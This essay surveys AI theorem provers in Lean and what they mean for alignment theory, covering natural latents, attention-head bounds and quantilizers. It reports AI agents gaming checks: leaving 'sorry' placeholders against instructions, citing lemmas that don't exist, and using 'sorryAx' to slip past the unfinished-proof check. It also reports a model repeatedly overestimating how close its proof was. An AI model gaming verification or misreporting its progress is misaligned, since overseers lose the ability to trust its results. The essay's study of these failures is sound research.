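After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested simpler agents on the nine solved problems. The basic loop, which had neither AlphaProof nor the shared pool, solved all nine. The full agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic loop on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone solved none, and the basic loop solved none when it used smaller Gemini models. Most of the ability therefore came from the general-purpose model and Lean's error messages.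 The DeepMind team hadn't expected this, because simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems when the team planned the run. The comparison slightly favours the full agent, because it leaves out the 344 problems that the full agent failed to solve, some of which the basic loop might have solved.

Inference cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the failures, and nobody knew in advance which nine problems would be solved. If every attempt had cost $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, but someone with a single important question would probably spend a few hundred dollars or more without getting a solution.

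The failures often followed one of two patterns. In the first, the agent put the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that nearly restated the theorem, and left that lemma as `sorry`, even when told not to. In the second, it relied on lemmas that it described as known results from the literature but that didn't exist. A reader could miss either problem in a prose proof, but in Lean the `sorry` stays in the file and marks the proof as incomplete.

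DeepMind also tried the agent on 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini translated these into Lean, so the risk of mistranslation was higher. As a safeguard, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers judged new and correctly translated.

The result closest to alignment theory came from optimization. It concerns anchored gradient descent-ascent, a method for games in which one player tries to raise a number and the other tries to lower it. The researchers didn't specify the step sizes, and the agent found a schedule for them along with a proof that the error after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which improves on the earlier bound. Like the regret bound for online gradient descent, the theorem requires well-behaved (here convex-concave)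 payoffs, which neural networks don't have.

The agent solved the wrong version of one problem. The problem, from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, is whether two classes of functions are the same. The agent settled it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search found a possible counterexample to the intended version, the researchers stated it in Lean, and the agent proved that it is a counterexample.

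### Unfinished proofs in working projects

Erdős problems and competition problems use standard definitions. One company's prover has solved 99.4 per cent of PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university competition. But a Lean project about debate would need its own definitions of judges, protocols and honest strategies, and most of its lemmas would be about objects that were not in any prover's training data.

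*SorryDB* comes closer to this by using proofs that people have left as `sorry` in Lean projects they are still working on. Letson and colleagues collected 5,663 of these gaps from 78 public projects in January 2026 and tested AI systems on 1,000 recent ones. More than half came from projects that formalize a particular theorem or theory, and the rest from teaching materials, libraries, tools and benchmarks.

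| System | One attempt | Any of 32 separate attempts | Up to 16 attempts with Lean's errors returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's built-in tactics | 8.4% | – | – |
| Kimina Prover 8B | 1.8% | 7.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 10.8% | 20.5% | 27.9% |
| Gemini Flash 3 with library search | – | – | 30.3% |

Together, the systems solved 35.7 per cent of the problems. Sixteen attempts with error messages solved more than 32 attempts without them. Kimina Prover, which was trained mainly on competition problems, did worse on its first attempt than Lean's ordinary tactics, although it was also trained on an older version of Lean. Scores were highest on teaching materials and lowest on projects that formalize new mathematics, which are the most similar to what alignment researchers would write.

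One gap came from a project on Brownian motion, the mathematics of random jitter. The project defines a type of path that may jump but has to behave well on both sides of each jump. The task was to prove that if a path is of this type, so is its squared distance from zero. Goedel Prover outlined a proof but left `sorry` at every step. Gemini with library search cited a lemma that doesn't exist. Gemini without the search tool used the project's own two-part definition and proved each part directly. A prover working with new definitions of oversight or corrigibility would constantly have to work directly from the definitions in this way.

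The 30 per cent figure is probably too low as an estimate of what provers can do now. The models date from late 2025, and in the test they couldn't add lemmas or import more of the library, as a person would. Some of the gaps may also be impossible to fill because the statements are false. On the other hand, some agents cheated by using `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, to get past the check for unfinished proofs, and the researchers had to write a script to catch this.

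### Finding the argument in prose first

A prover working in Lean must spell out every routine step, even when the main idea may turn out to be useless. A prover that starts in prose can test the idea first. A general-purpose model looks for an argument in ordinary mathematical language. AI agents then break the argument into definitions and lemmas, state these in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and use Lean's error messages to fill in the missing proofs. If the agents can't prove a lemma, either the prose argument has a gap or the Lean statement is a bad translation, and they have to work out which. The two approaches overlap, since DeepMind's agent also wrote plans in English.

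Anthropic followed this order in August 2026. Its AI model, Claude, had been asked to attack the Riemann hypothesis. It didn't succeed at the time, but it found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, and wrote it up as a paper. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the argument while Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean.

The same month, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing problems. An internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to write the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI says its staff helped with the writing and the formalization but that the mathematical arguments came from the model. People also chose which results to publish. The tokens used to find all ten solutions cost about $2,000, or $200 per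 problem. As with the Erdős problems, this figure excludes spending on problems the model failed to solve, and the announcement doesn't give the number of those problems.

Some of the ten are in fields close to the theory of debate. One is a lower bound on the size of any formula for the permanent, a relative of the determinant. For an n-by-n matrix, the formula must have at least on the order of n⁴/log n operations. The open problem about a judge who must inspect log₂ n + 6 bits also needs a lower bound, but for circuits of logic gates rather than formulas that add and multiply. Another of the ten is about games in which two players use quantum physics to coordinate. If they can't always win one round, their chance of winning every round falls exponentially with the number of rounds played at once.

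Formalization has also become much faster. In September, OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize it, whereas OpenAI took 17 hours to verify it in Lean. The estimate assumes 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times as much for a page of a research paper, which is little more than a guess. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the AI was nearly 800 times faster.

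The next result was on matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. Mathematicians had been finding faster methods since 1969, and by this autumn the best exponent was just above 2.37. In early October, OpenAI posted a paper that lowered it to 9/4 for complex numbers. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company said the work came from an unnamed internal model. When n is 1,000, n³ is a billion and n^(9/4) is about 5.6 million, although the constant factors may be large. In November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that 9/4 is the exact limit for every number system. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) notes that it comes with only a partial machine-checked proof. The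 November paper names OpenAI as its only author, so it's hard to tell how much people guided the work.

By contrast, Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the published proof of the Riemann hypothesis is entirely formal, with no accompanying conventional paper. Alpöge also steered the work more than OpenAI's staff say they steered theirs. In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he was already trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of that setting for the real problem. He writes that Claude then did much of the technical work and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

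His timeline starts on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. Understanding the proof will take longer. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that mathematicians don't yet know why the theorem is true.

Few people expected this so soon. Mowshowitz notes that forecasts on the site Metaculus put it in the 2040s as recently as July, and still put it in 2035 just before the announcement. In May, DeepMind's researchers had written that most Erdős problems were out of reach, let alone problems that need extensive new theory. Six months later, Claude and Alpöge had solved one. Any list of what AI provers can't do should include the date it was written, because it can quickly become outdated.

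### What the solved problems have in common

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Sutherland reproduces, is two lines long. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, except for the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. (The statement also excludes s = 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but must have one in Lean.) The statement is this short because Mathlib already had complex numbers and the zeta function. It required no new mathematics, although Alpöge and Claude needed a great deal for the proof.

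For the other solved problems too, mathematicians had agreed on the question, usually decades earlier, and everyone could tell when the problem was finished. The definitions were either in Mathlib or easy to add. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that their successes were concentrated in areas where Mathlib is mature and problems often split into manageable parts. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should generalize to anything one can definitely test. That would include much of the work of making AI more capable, but only part of alignment.

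The problem about log₂ n + 6 bits suits AI provers well, because its definitions are short and a proof would clearly settle it. New regret bounds and impossibility theorems about debate protocols are also suitable, once someone has defined the protocols in Lean. Even a far better prover couldn't prove that debate training produces honest neural networks, because nobody has defined "honest" for a neural network in a way that a theorem could use.

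Between these are design problems, where researchers know roughly what they want but not which protocol or training rule would provide it. Provers can help here because they can fill in blanks. DeepMind's agent had to choose an answer for problem 125 and a step-size schedule for the optimization problem, and prove that both worked. An alignment researcher could similarly leave the payoff rule of a debate blank and ask for one under which honesty is the best strategy and the judge reads at most a certain number of bits. But the statement would have to rule out useless answers. If it didn't require dishonest debaters to do worse, a rule that gives every debater the same payoff would satisfy it, since honesty would then be as good as any other strategy.

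## Has AI proved anything that alignment researchers wanted?

AI has proved some things that alignment researchers wanted, but not many. The clearest case is a conjecture from agent foundations about natural latents, a proposed definition of shared concepts. In April 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell, two researchers in the field, offered $500 for a proof. They announced their own proof that August, but it contained a fatal error. In August 2026, Lorell posted a new proof in Lean, made with help from frontier language models. Like the famous problems, the conjecture can be stated in a few lines using standard definitions, in this case from information theory, but the people who posed it wanted the answer for alignment.

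### Concepts that two agents would share

An AI system may predict the world as well as a person does but use different concepts. A developer who wants the AI to pursue or avoid something then has to find that thing among the AI's concepts, and it may not be there. In a passage quoted in *Introduction*, a post about Gaussian natural latents, the alignment researcher Nate Soares imagines Wentworth hoping that concepts have a common format, and that people who mastered it could understand an advanced AI's concepts and perhaps select the ones it should optimize for. The imaginary Wentworth calls this a big chunk of the problem, though not all of it.

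A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for latents with two properties, mediation and redundancy. For two observations X and Y, mediation means that once you know the latent, X gives you no further information about Y. Redundancy means that you can work out the latent from X alone, and also from Y alone. Temperature has both properties when X and Y are the detailed states of two distant chunks of gas in equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give you no further information about those in the other.

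Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X and Y, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy, it is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. This is because X and Y are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, but Alice can still compute her latent from either one. Two independent quantities can't always agree unless neither varies, so Alice's latent has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

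Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use either X or Y as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X alone and of Y alone.

If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, she can know that her concept has a translation into his without looking inside him. This guarantee is unusually strong, but it requires Alice and Bob to agree about the predictions and about how to divide the world into X and Y. It also shows only that a translation exists, not how to find it among the billions of numbers in a neural network.

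### Measuring the errors in bits

Real concepts satisfy these conditions only approximately. For example, two rain gauges a few kilometres apart might each record rain on half of all days and disagree on 10 per cent of days. Before you look at either gauge, your uncertainty about its reading is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. Once you see one gauge, your uncertainty about the other falls to −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.469 bits. The two readings therefore share 0.531 bits of information.

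The mediation error is the information that X and Y still share once you know the latent. You can measure the redundancy errors in two ways. The deterministic version measures your remaining uncertainty about the latent after seeing X alone, and separately after seeing Y alone. The stochastic version is less strict and measures only how much more you would learn about the latent by also seeing the other observation.

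We can compare three latents for the rain gauges. One never changes, and another copies the first gauge. The third is noisy. When the gauges agree, it gives their shared reading 95 per cent of the time and the opposite reading otherwise. When they disagree, it gives either reading with equal probability.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, stochastic | Redundancy errors, deterministic |
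|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Copies the first gauge | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0 and 0.469 |
| Noisy | 0.079 | 0.095 and 0.095 | 0.453 and 0.453 |

The noisy latent is the best of the three by the stochastic measure, with a total error of 0.27 bits, but the worst by the deterministic measure, because nobody can predict the noise.

Stochastic latents are awkward because they can contain unrelated noise. You can attach a hundred unrelated coin tosses to any latent without changing its stochastic errors. Two people could then have stochastic natural latents for the same observations that differ by a hundred random bits, and neither latent would be a function of the other. The forum post that introduced Wentworth and Lorell's paper, also called *Natural Latents*, says that because an earlier paper of theirs used the stochastic version, everything in it had an "ugly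 and confusing caveat".

They had used it anyway because it seemed to cover more cases. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the example of someone who rolls a biased die in two batches of 1,000. Either batch gives a reasonably precise estimate of the bias, but neither can determine its later decimal places. The exact bias therefore satisfies mediation but has a large deterministic redundancy error. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but leaves the two batches slightly dependent.

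The conjecture is that a good compromise always exists. Lorell eventually proved a form of it that concerns the total of the three errors. There is a constant C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times the stochastic total of any latent. For the rain gauges, the best deterministic latent copies one gauge and has a total error of 0.469 bits, about 1.7 times that of the noisy one. If C is small in general, researchers can use deterministic latents and lose little. They could also look for stochastic latents in data, which is fairly easy, and know that a deterministic one exists too.

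### The proof that failed

Wentworth and Lorell posted the bounty on 21 April 2025 and spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves. One reader suggested an approach to Google's Gemini, but it couldn't produce a proof. On 22 August, Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty with their own proof, which had a constant of 9. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they wrote that the problem had been a serious bottleneck and that they expected the result to be foundational for basically all their later work on natural latents.

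Their proof began by resampling the latent, drawing a new value at random with the probabilities that X implies for the old one. The new latent depends on Y only through X, so one of the stochastic redundancy errors falls to zero. An earlier theorem of theirs was supposed to guarantee that the other redundancy error grows by at most a fixed factor. The rest of the proof picked a latent that no other could beat on all three errors at once, and merged any of its values that implied the same probabilities for the observations.

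Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof for practice, hoping to improve the constant. After about 20 hours, they found a fatal flaw in the theorem about resampling, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). To compare two probability distributions, that theorem's proof shrank the difference between them until a simple approximation applied. But the approximation requires the ratio of the probabilities to approach 1, and the proof shrank some of the probabilities along with the difference. If an outcome has probability 0.002 under one distribution and 0.001 under the other, dividing both by a thousand makes the difference tiny but leaves the ratio at 2.

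They also found a counterexample in which resampling multiplied the error by more than 10. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it to show that the factor could be arbitrarily large. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples before and attributed them to rounding errors in the software. One of the two people who found the flaw had also suspected rounding errors and spent a full day looking for the bug. The suspicion was reasonable because the examples involve extremely unlikely outcomes, with probabilities such as 10⁻⁹⁰.

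The proof had failed, but the conjecture could still be true. While trying to repair the argument, Wentworth and Lorell got a smaller lemma after an evening's back and forth with a language model. If you force a latent to satisfy first one redundancy condition and then the other, the lemma bounds the total distortion by the sum of the distortions from forcing each condition separately. Its proof is short and anyone familiar with information theory can check it by hand, but the lemma wasn't enough to prove the conjecture.

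Gillen and Harwood spent the following months trying to prove the conjecture themselves. They nearly succeeded for two fair bits, such as the readings of the rain gauges. They found a formula for what appears to be the best stochastic latent. Its worst ratio is about 1.82, which occurs when the bits disagree about 11 per cent of the time. They proved that no small change improves this latent, but not that it is the best possible.

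Their plan for the general case started from three latents that are always available: a constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y. If the best of these were never much worse than the best stochastic latent, the conjecture would follow. A reader pointed out that this condition fails when X and Y are strings of 2,000 random bits, with the first 1,000 bits matching and the rest unrelated. The shared half is then a natural latent with no error, but each of the three latents above has an error of 1,000 bits.

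In January 2026, Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem "in the next year or two", and it was solved seven months later.

### From 1,771 to less than 7

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to use frontier models to formalize and prove the conjecture. On 11 August 2026 he published a Lean proof with a constant of 1,771. He didn't write out the argument in prose, because he thought it was too ugly to show anyone.

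Other people with similar tools had failed. One researcher prompted Anthropic's Claude Fable in the background for about two weeks, and it produced a claimed proof of a similar result with a large constant. The researcher didn't trust it and asked for a Lean version. Over another week, the model found and fixed dozens of flaws and repeatedly estimated that it needed only a couple more sessions. The researcher gave up without knowing how much of the argument was correct. Another reader had been running models on the problem to use up a weekly token allowance, also without success. Lorell's proof is therefore a success among several failures, and nobody has counted the other attempts.

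The best evidence that Lorell's proof proves the right statement came from someone who had independently written the conjecture in Lean by hand before Lorell's post appeared. This person added a little code to connect the two versions and showed that Lorell's proof also proves the handwritten statement. It also passed comparator, the strict check for untrusted proofs. Readers therefore don't have to trust an AI's translation of the problem.

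With a constant of 1,771, the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful in the field's own examples. In one example from Wentworth and Lorell's paper, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then flips it another 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely at the start. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, so a latent that never changes has a total error of about 3.9 bits. If the latent is the bias, the mediation error is zero and each stochastic redundancy error is about half a bit, because a second batch narrows the estimate by a factor of √2. The stochastic errors total about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 1,771 bits, which is far worse than the 3.9 bits from a latent that never changes. A constant of 2 would guarantee an error of at most about 2 bits, well below 3.9.

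Contributors soon improved it. Claude Fable brought the constant down to 698, and later versions reached 517, 96 and then less than 7. Another Claude model checked the 698 version and found that the proof compiled and relied only on the three standard axioms. But the project's main theorem still stated 1,771, so anyone who imported it at that point would have got the older number.

With a constant of 7, the theorem becomes informative for Carol when she flips the coin a million times in each batch, because the batches then share about 8.9 bits. The original bounty was for a factor of roughly 2 or 3, with anything much larger left to the judges' discretion.

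The constant can't fall much further. Gillen and Harwood's searches had run for tens of hours on variables with two or three values and never found a ratio above about 1.82. Lorell's experiments suggested 1.838. A contributor then found a case that needs a constant of at least 1.948, and the lower bound is now above 2. That bound comes from interval arithmetic, in which the computer carries an upper and a lower limit through every calculation so that rounding can't affect the conclusion. Readers have to trust the program that did the calculation, because the bound hasn't been proved in Lean. The best constant is therefore between 2 and 7, and the small cases had suggested a value that was slightly too low.

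### A stricter version that is false

When the errors are added together, a deterministic latent can make up for a large mediation error with small redundancy errors. One contributor wanted a stricter result, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error is no larger than the stochastic latent's and its redundancy error is at most a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's. Another reader replied with a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. The counterexample is short enough to work through by hand, unlike the proof of the main theorem.

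In the rain gauge example, the two gauges disagree on 10 per cent of days. Suppose a latent reveals the first gauge's reading on a random 10 per cent of days and is blank on the rest. On blank days the readings still share 0.531 bits, so the mediation error is 0.9 × 0.531, or 0.478 bits. The second gauge's reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the first, but this matters only on the days when the latent reveals the first reading. One stochastic redundancy error is therefore 0.1 × 0.469, or 0.047 bits, and the other is zero.

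We now look for a deterministic latent with a mediation error of at most 0.478. A latent that never changes has an error of 0.531, which is slightly too high. To see how much error any other latent has, we can arrange the four possible pairs of readings in a ring so that neighboring pairs share one gauge's reading: dry–dry, dry–wet, wet–wet, wet–dry. A latent that takes more than one value must change at least twice around the ring.

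Each change adds to the redundancy error. Suppose the latent has different values for dry–dry and dry–wet. When the first gauge reads dry, someone who sees only that gauge has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the latent's value. The gauge reads dry on half of all days, so the change adds 0.235 bits to the error. Two changes add 0.469 bits, ten times the stochastic figure of 0.047. For a latent that reveals the reading on only 1 per cent of days, the ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as the reveals get rarer, so no constant can work.

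This attack fails against the version that uses the sum. The blank-or-reveal latent has a stochastic total of 0.478 + 0.047 = 0.525 bits, while copying the first gauge gives a total of only 0.469. The blank-or-reveal latent behaves like the unchanging one on 90 per cent of days and like the copy on the other 10 per cent, so its total is a weighted average of their totals, 0.531 and 0.469. Whatever the numbers, at least one of those two totals must be no higher than the average.

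The stricter version also fails only because its limit on mediation error is so exact. If the deterministic latent is allowed 0.06 bits more mediation error than the stochastic one, the unchanging latent qualifies, and it has no redundancy error. The contributor accepted that the original proposal was false and started looking at a weaker one.

### Does the theorem matter?

The same group has extended the theorem from two observations to any number, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The constant in this version depends on the number of observations. Its author was happy with the formal statement, but noticed after posting it that it covered latents you can still recover when any one observation is left out. The intended theorem was about latents you can recover from any single observation. A later update covers both cases and those in between.

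Opinions of the result's value have become less favourable. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected it to support nearly everything they did next. A year later, a contributor who had used many tokens on the problem called it a fun challenge but doubted that it was particularly important to the wider research programme compared with many other open questions.

The paper's own theorems support the second view. The proof that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's uses the deterministic definition directly, so it was already valid without the AI-assisted theorem. The AI-assisted theorem shows that this definition excludes less than it might seem to. That helps anyone who finds a stochastic latent in real data, but it doesn't show that neural networks contain natural latents for the things people care about. One participant in the discussion under Lorell's post expects a proof with a nearly optimal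 constant to reveal much more about the structure of the problem than proofs with looser constants, and that insight could be worth more than the theorem.

### The other cases are few

So far, the only clear case of an AI system proving a conjecture that alignment researchers had already posed concerns natural latents. The closest to a second case is a pilot project in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The question in its proposal, on the funding site Manifund, is how many attention heads a network needs to represent a given Boolean function, which takes yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output. An attention head is a component of a language model that brings information from earlier words to the current one by taking a weighted average over them.

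The post *how many attention heads do you need to do xor* works out the simplest interesting case. The network reads two bits, a and b, followed by an equals sign, where it should report whether the bits differ (the XOR function). The network has only one layer of attention, and it answers yes if a weighted sum of its outputs exceeds a threshold.

One head can't compute the XOR of a and b. Its output is a fraction. The denominator adds up how strongly the head attends to each position, so it is the sum of a term that depends on a, a term that depends on b, and a constant. The numerator has the same form. Subtracting the threshold from the fraction and multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, gives a quantity s(a, b) that is positive exactly when the answer is yes. This quantity also has the same form, so s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0), because both sides add up the same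 terms. But XOR would require the left side to be negative and the right side to be positive.

Two attention heads are enough to compute whether two bits differ. One head matches 0s, the other matches 1s, and each outputs the share of its attention that falls on matching bits. The bits differ if the two outputs add up to more than 1. If a head gives matching bits a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0, the standard attention formula puts 58 per cent of its attention on a single matching bit, or 84 per cent in total on two. When the bits differ, each head has one match and the outputs add up to about 1.15. When they are the same, one head has two matches, the other has none, and the total is about 0.84.

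The pilot addresses the same question for Boolean functions in general, which is much harder. It was planned for August to November 2026, with several frontier models proposing theorems and proving them in Lean while a person set the high-level questions. It had raised $17,800, plus a separate $1,920 grant for AI subscriptions. The proposal describes the results of early runs as impressive but doesn't state any of the theorems.

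Its organizer names two likely ways it could fail. The models might need so much expert steering that people could do the work as quickly without them, and theorems about attention heads might not combine into theorems about whole networks. The XOR result shows why the second worry is serious. A single attention head can compute XOR when a feed-forward layer follows it, as one normally does in language models, so a lower bound for one component may no longer hold once another is added.

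AI has done more in neighbouring fields. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) describes work on Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a fast optimization method from 1983. Ryu, a professor at UCLA, wanted to know whether the method's extra momentum leaves it stable. He worked on the question with GPT-5 for about 12 hours over three days. The model's key suggestion was wrong as written, but Ryu saw something useful in it, corrected it and wrote the final proof himself. That account was published nine months apart from Lorell's post, in which models had produced a proof that Lorell hadn't read closely.

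Information theory, the field that natural latents belong to, has had several AI-assisted results recently, and *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) lists some of them. This part of alignment theory therefore uses mathematics that AI provers can handle.

*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) addresses a question close to the one behind natural latents, which is whether a learning system will pick out the same underlying variables that people would. The paper studies when a network that learns by prediction recovers a hidden signal despite irrelevant variation. The researchers used generative AI to translate part of the main theorem's proof into Lean. The Lean version assumes certain independence properties that successful training should produce, and proves that the signal can then be recovered. The step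 from the training objective to those properties is proved only in prose.

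## How does a safety claim become a statement a computer can check?

The natural latents conjecture had an exact statement before any AI system worked on it, but many safety claims start as an English sentence, such as "this agent won't do anything much riskier than a person would". Someone has to turn that sentence into definitions and a theorem before a prover can help, and the translation can introduce errors that the kernel doesn't detect. Quantilizers are a good example because the mathematics is short.

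Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility. Such agents are a problem because their utility functions usually leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market, with a utility function that ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades a human would make, weighted by how often they would make them. It ranks those actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. An action that a human would almost never take stays unlikely, even if its expected utility is very high.

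### From the sentence to a formula

The safety claim is that a quantilizer can't be much more dangerous than the trusted distribution. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Let c(a) be the action's cost, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. Nobody needs to know the costs, but they can't be negative. The claim is then that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution:

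Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

To find Q, we go down the ranking from the best action and collect each action's trusted probability until the total reaches q. The last action we reach usually has more probability than we need, so we take only part of it. Then we divide each collected amount by q so that the probabilities add up to 1. With ten equally likely actions and a q of 0.25, we collect 0.1 from each of the best two actions and 0.05 from the third. Dividing by 0.25 gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

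The procedure never collects more than D(a) from any action, so Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) isn't negative, and summing over all actions proves the bound. If q is 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times the trusted one, and if q is 0.01, it is at most 100 times. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies whose costs are limited in this way.

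The bound can't be any tighter. If the top action costs 1 and the others cost nothing, the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.1 and the quantilizer has 0.4, exactly 1/q times as much. The forum post *when to use quantilization* notes more generally that if a strategy makes any action much more likely than the trusted distribution does, all the hidden cost could fall on that action.

Now suppose a programmer, to keep things simple, doesn't split the third action and keeps only the whole actions that fit within the top 25 per cent. That leaves two actions with a probability of 0.5 each, so the expected cost is 0.5, which exceeds the bound of 0.4. "Pick at random from the top quarter" could describe either version. Rounding up to three whole actions would satisfy the bound, since each would have a probability of one third, but that agent is a quantilizer with a q of 0.3.

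Even a careful written definition can be ambiguous. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the boundary action correctly but identifies it by its utility, so the definition doesn't specify which action to split when several tie at the boundary. If all ten actions tie and someone treats the first in the ranking as the boundary, the formula gives that action a probability of 1, although the bound allows only 0.4. A footnote allows tied actions to go in any order, but it doesn't specify where to stop. Human readers can work out what Carey means, but a definition in Lean has to specify which action to split.

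### The same claim in Lean

One way to write the claim in Lean is:

```
variable {A : Type} [Fintype A] (D U c : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ)

noncomputable def better (a : A) : ℝ :=
  ∑ b, if U a < U b then D b else 0

noncomputable def quant (a : A) : ℝ :=
  min (D a) (max 0 (q - better D U a)) / q

theorem cost_bound (hD : ∀ a, 0 ≤ D a) (hq : 0 < q) (hq1 : q ≤ 1)
    (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
    ∑ a, quant D U q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, D a * c a) / q := sorry
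```

The first line introduces a finite set of actions `A`, the trusted probabilities `D`, the utilities `U`, the costs `c` and the number `q`. The function `better` adds up the trusted probability of every action with a higher utility than `a`. The function `quant` gives `a` what is left of `q` after subtracting that sum, limited to between 0 and `D a`, and then divides by `q`. The theorem assumes that no trusted probability is negative (`hD`), that `q` is above 0 (`hq`) and at most 1 (`hq1`), and that no cost is negative (`hc`).

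A proof of `cost_bound` is weak evidence that `quant` is right. If `quant` returned 0 for every action, the theorem would still be true, because an agent that never acts has no costs. It would also be true if `quant` returned `D a` and ignored the utilities. Two sanity-check lemmas rule these out:

```
theorem quant_dist (hD : ∀ a, 0 ≤ D a) (hD1 : ∑ a, D a = 1)
    (hq : 0 < q) (hq1 : q ≤ 1) (hU : Function.Injective U) :
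    (∀ a, 0 ≤ quant D U q a) ∧ ∑ a, quant D U q a = 1 := sorry

theorem quant_top (hD : ∀ a, 0 ≤ D a) (hq : 0 < q) (a b : A)
    (hab : U b < U a) (hb : 0 < quant D U q b) :
    quant D U q a = D a / q := sorry
```

The lemma `quant_dist` states that the quantilizer's probabilities aren't negative and add up to 1, which is false for the version that returns 0. The lemma `quant_top` states that if the quantilizer can pick `b`, it has already used all the trusted probability of every action `a` better than `b`. This is false for the version that copies `D`, except in special cases such as `q` = 1.

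The hypothesis `hU` in `quant_dist` means that no two actions have the same utility. The lemma needs it because `quant` can assign too much total probability when actions tie. If all ten actions tie, no action is better than any other, so each gets probability 0.4 and the total is 4 instead of 1. The theorem `cost_bound` is still true in this case, so proving it doesn't reveal the problem, but any attempt to prove `quant_dist` without `hU` will fail. Ties are common in practice, for example when the utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so adding a tie-breaking order to the definition is a better repair than assuming `hU`.

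When there are no ties, only one `quant` satisfies these three statements. (Applying `cost_bound` to a cost of 1 on a single action shows that that action's probability is at most `D a / q`, and the two lemmas determine the rest.) A researcher could therefore also replace the body of `quant` with `sorry` and let a prover find a definition that satisfies the statements. A Manifund proposal to formalize existing AI safety mathematics, which lists quantilizers among its candidates, allows this wherever the other statements determine a definition's meaning.

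### How a checked proof can mislead

Small changes to this file would leave it with a valid proof of something less useful, or with no real proof at all.

| Problem | Example | Why the proof passes |
|---|---|---|
| Altered definition | `quant` returns `D a` | The bound is also true of the trusted distribution |
| Added assumption | `cost_bound` also assumes that `q` is 1 | The quantilizer is then just the trusted distribution |
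| Contradictory assumptions | `cost_bound` also assumes that `D` adds up to both 1 and 2 | Anything follows from a contradiction |
| Extra axiom | One line declares the bound as an axiom | Lean accepts axioms without proof |
| Kernel bug | The kernel accepts an expression of the wrong type | The fault is in the checker itself |
| Misleading name | `cost_bound` becomes `agent_is_safe` | Names have no effect on what Lean checks |

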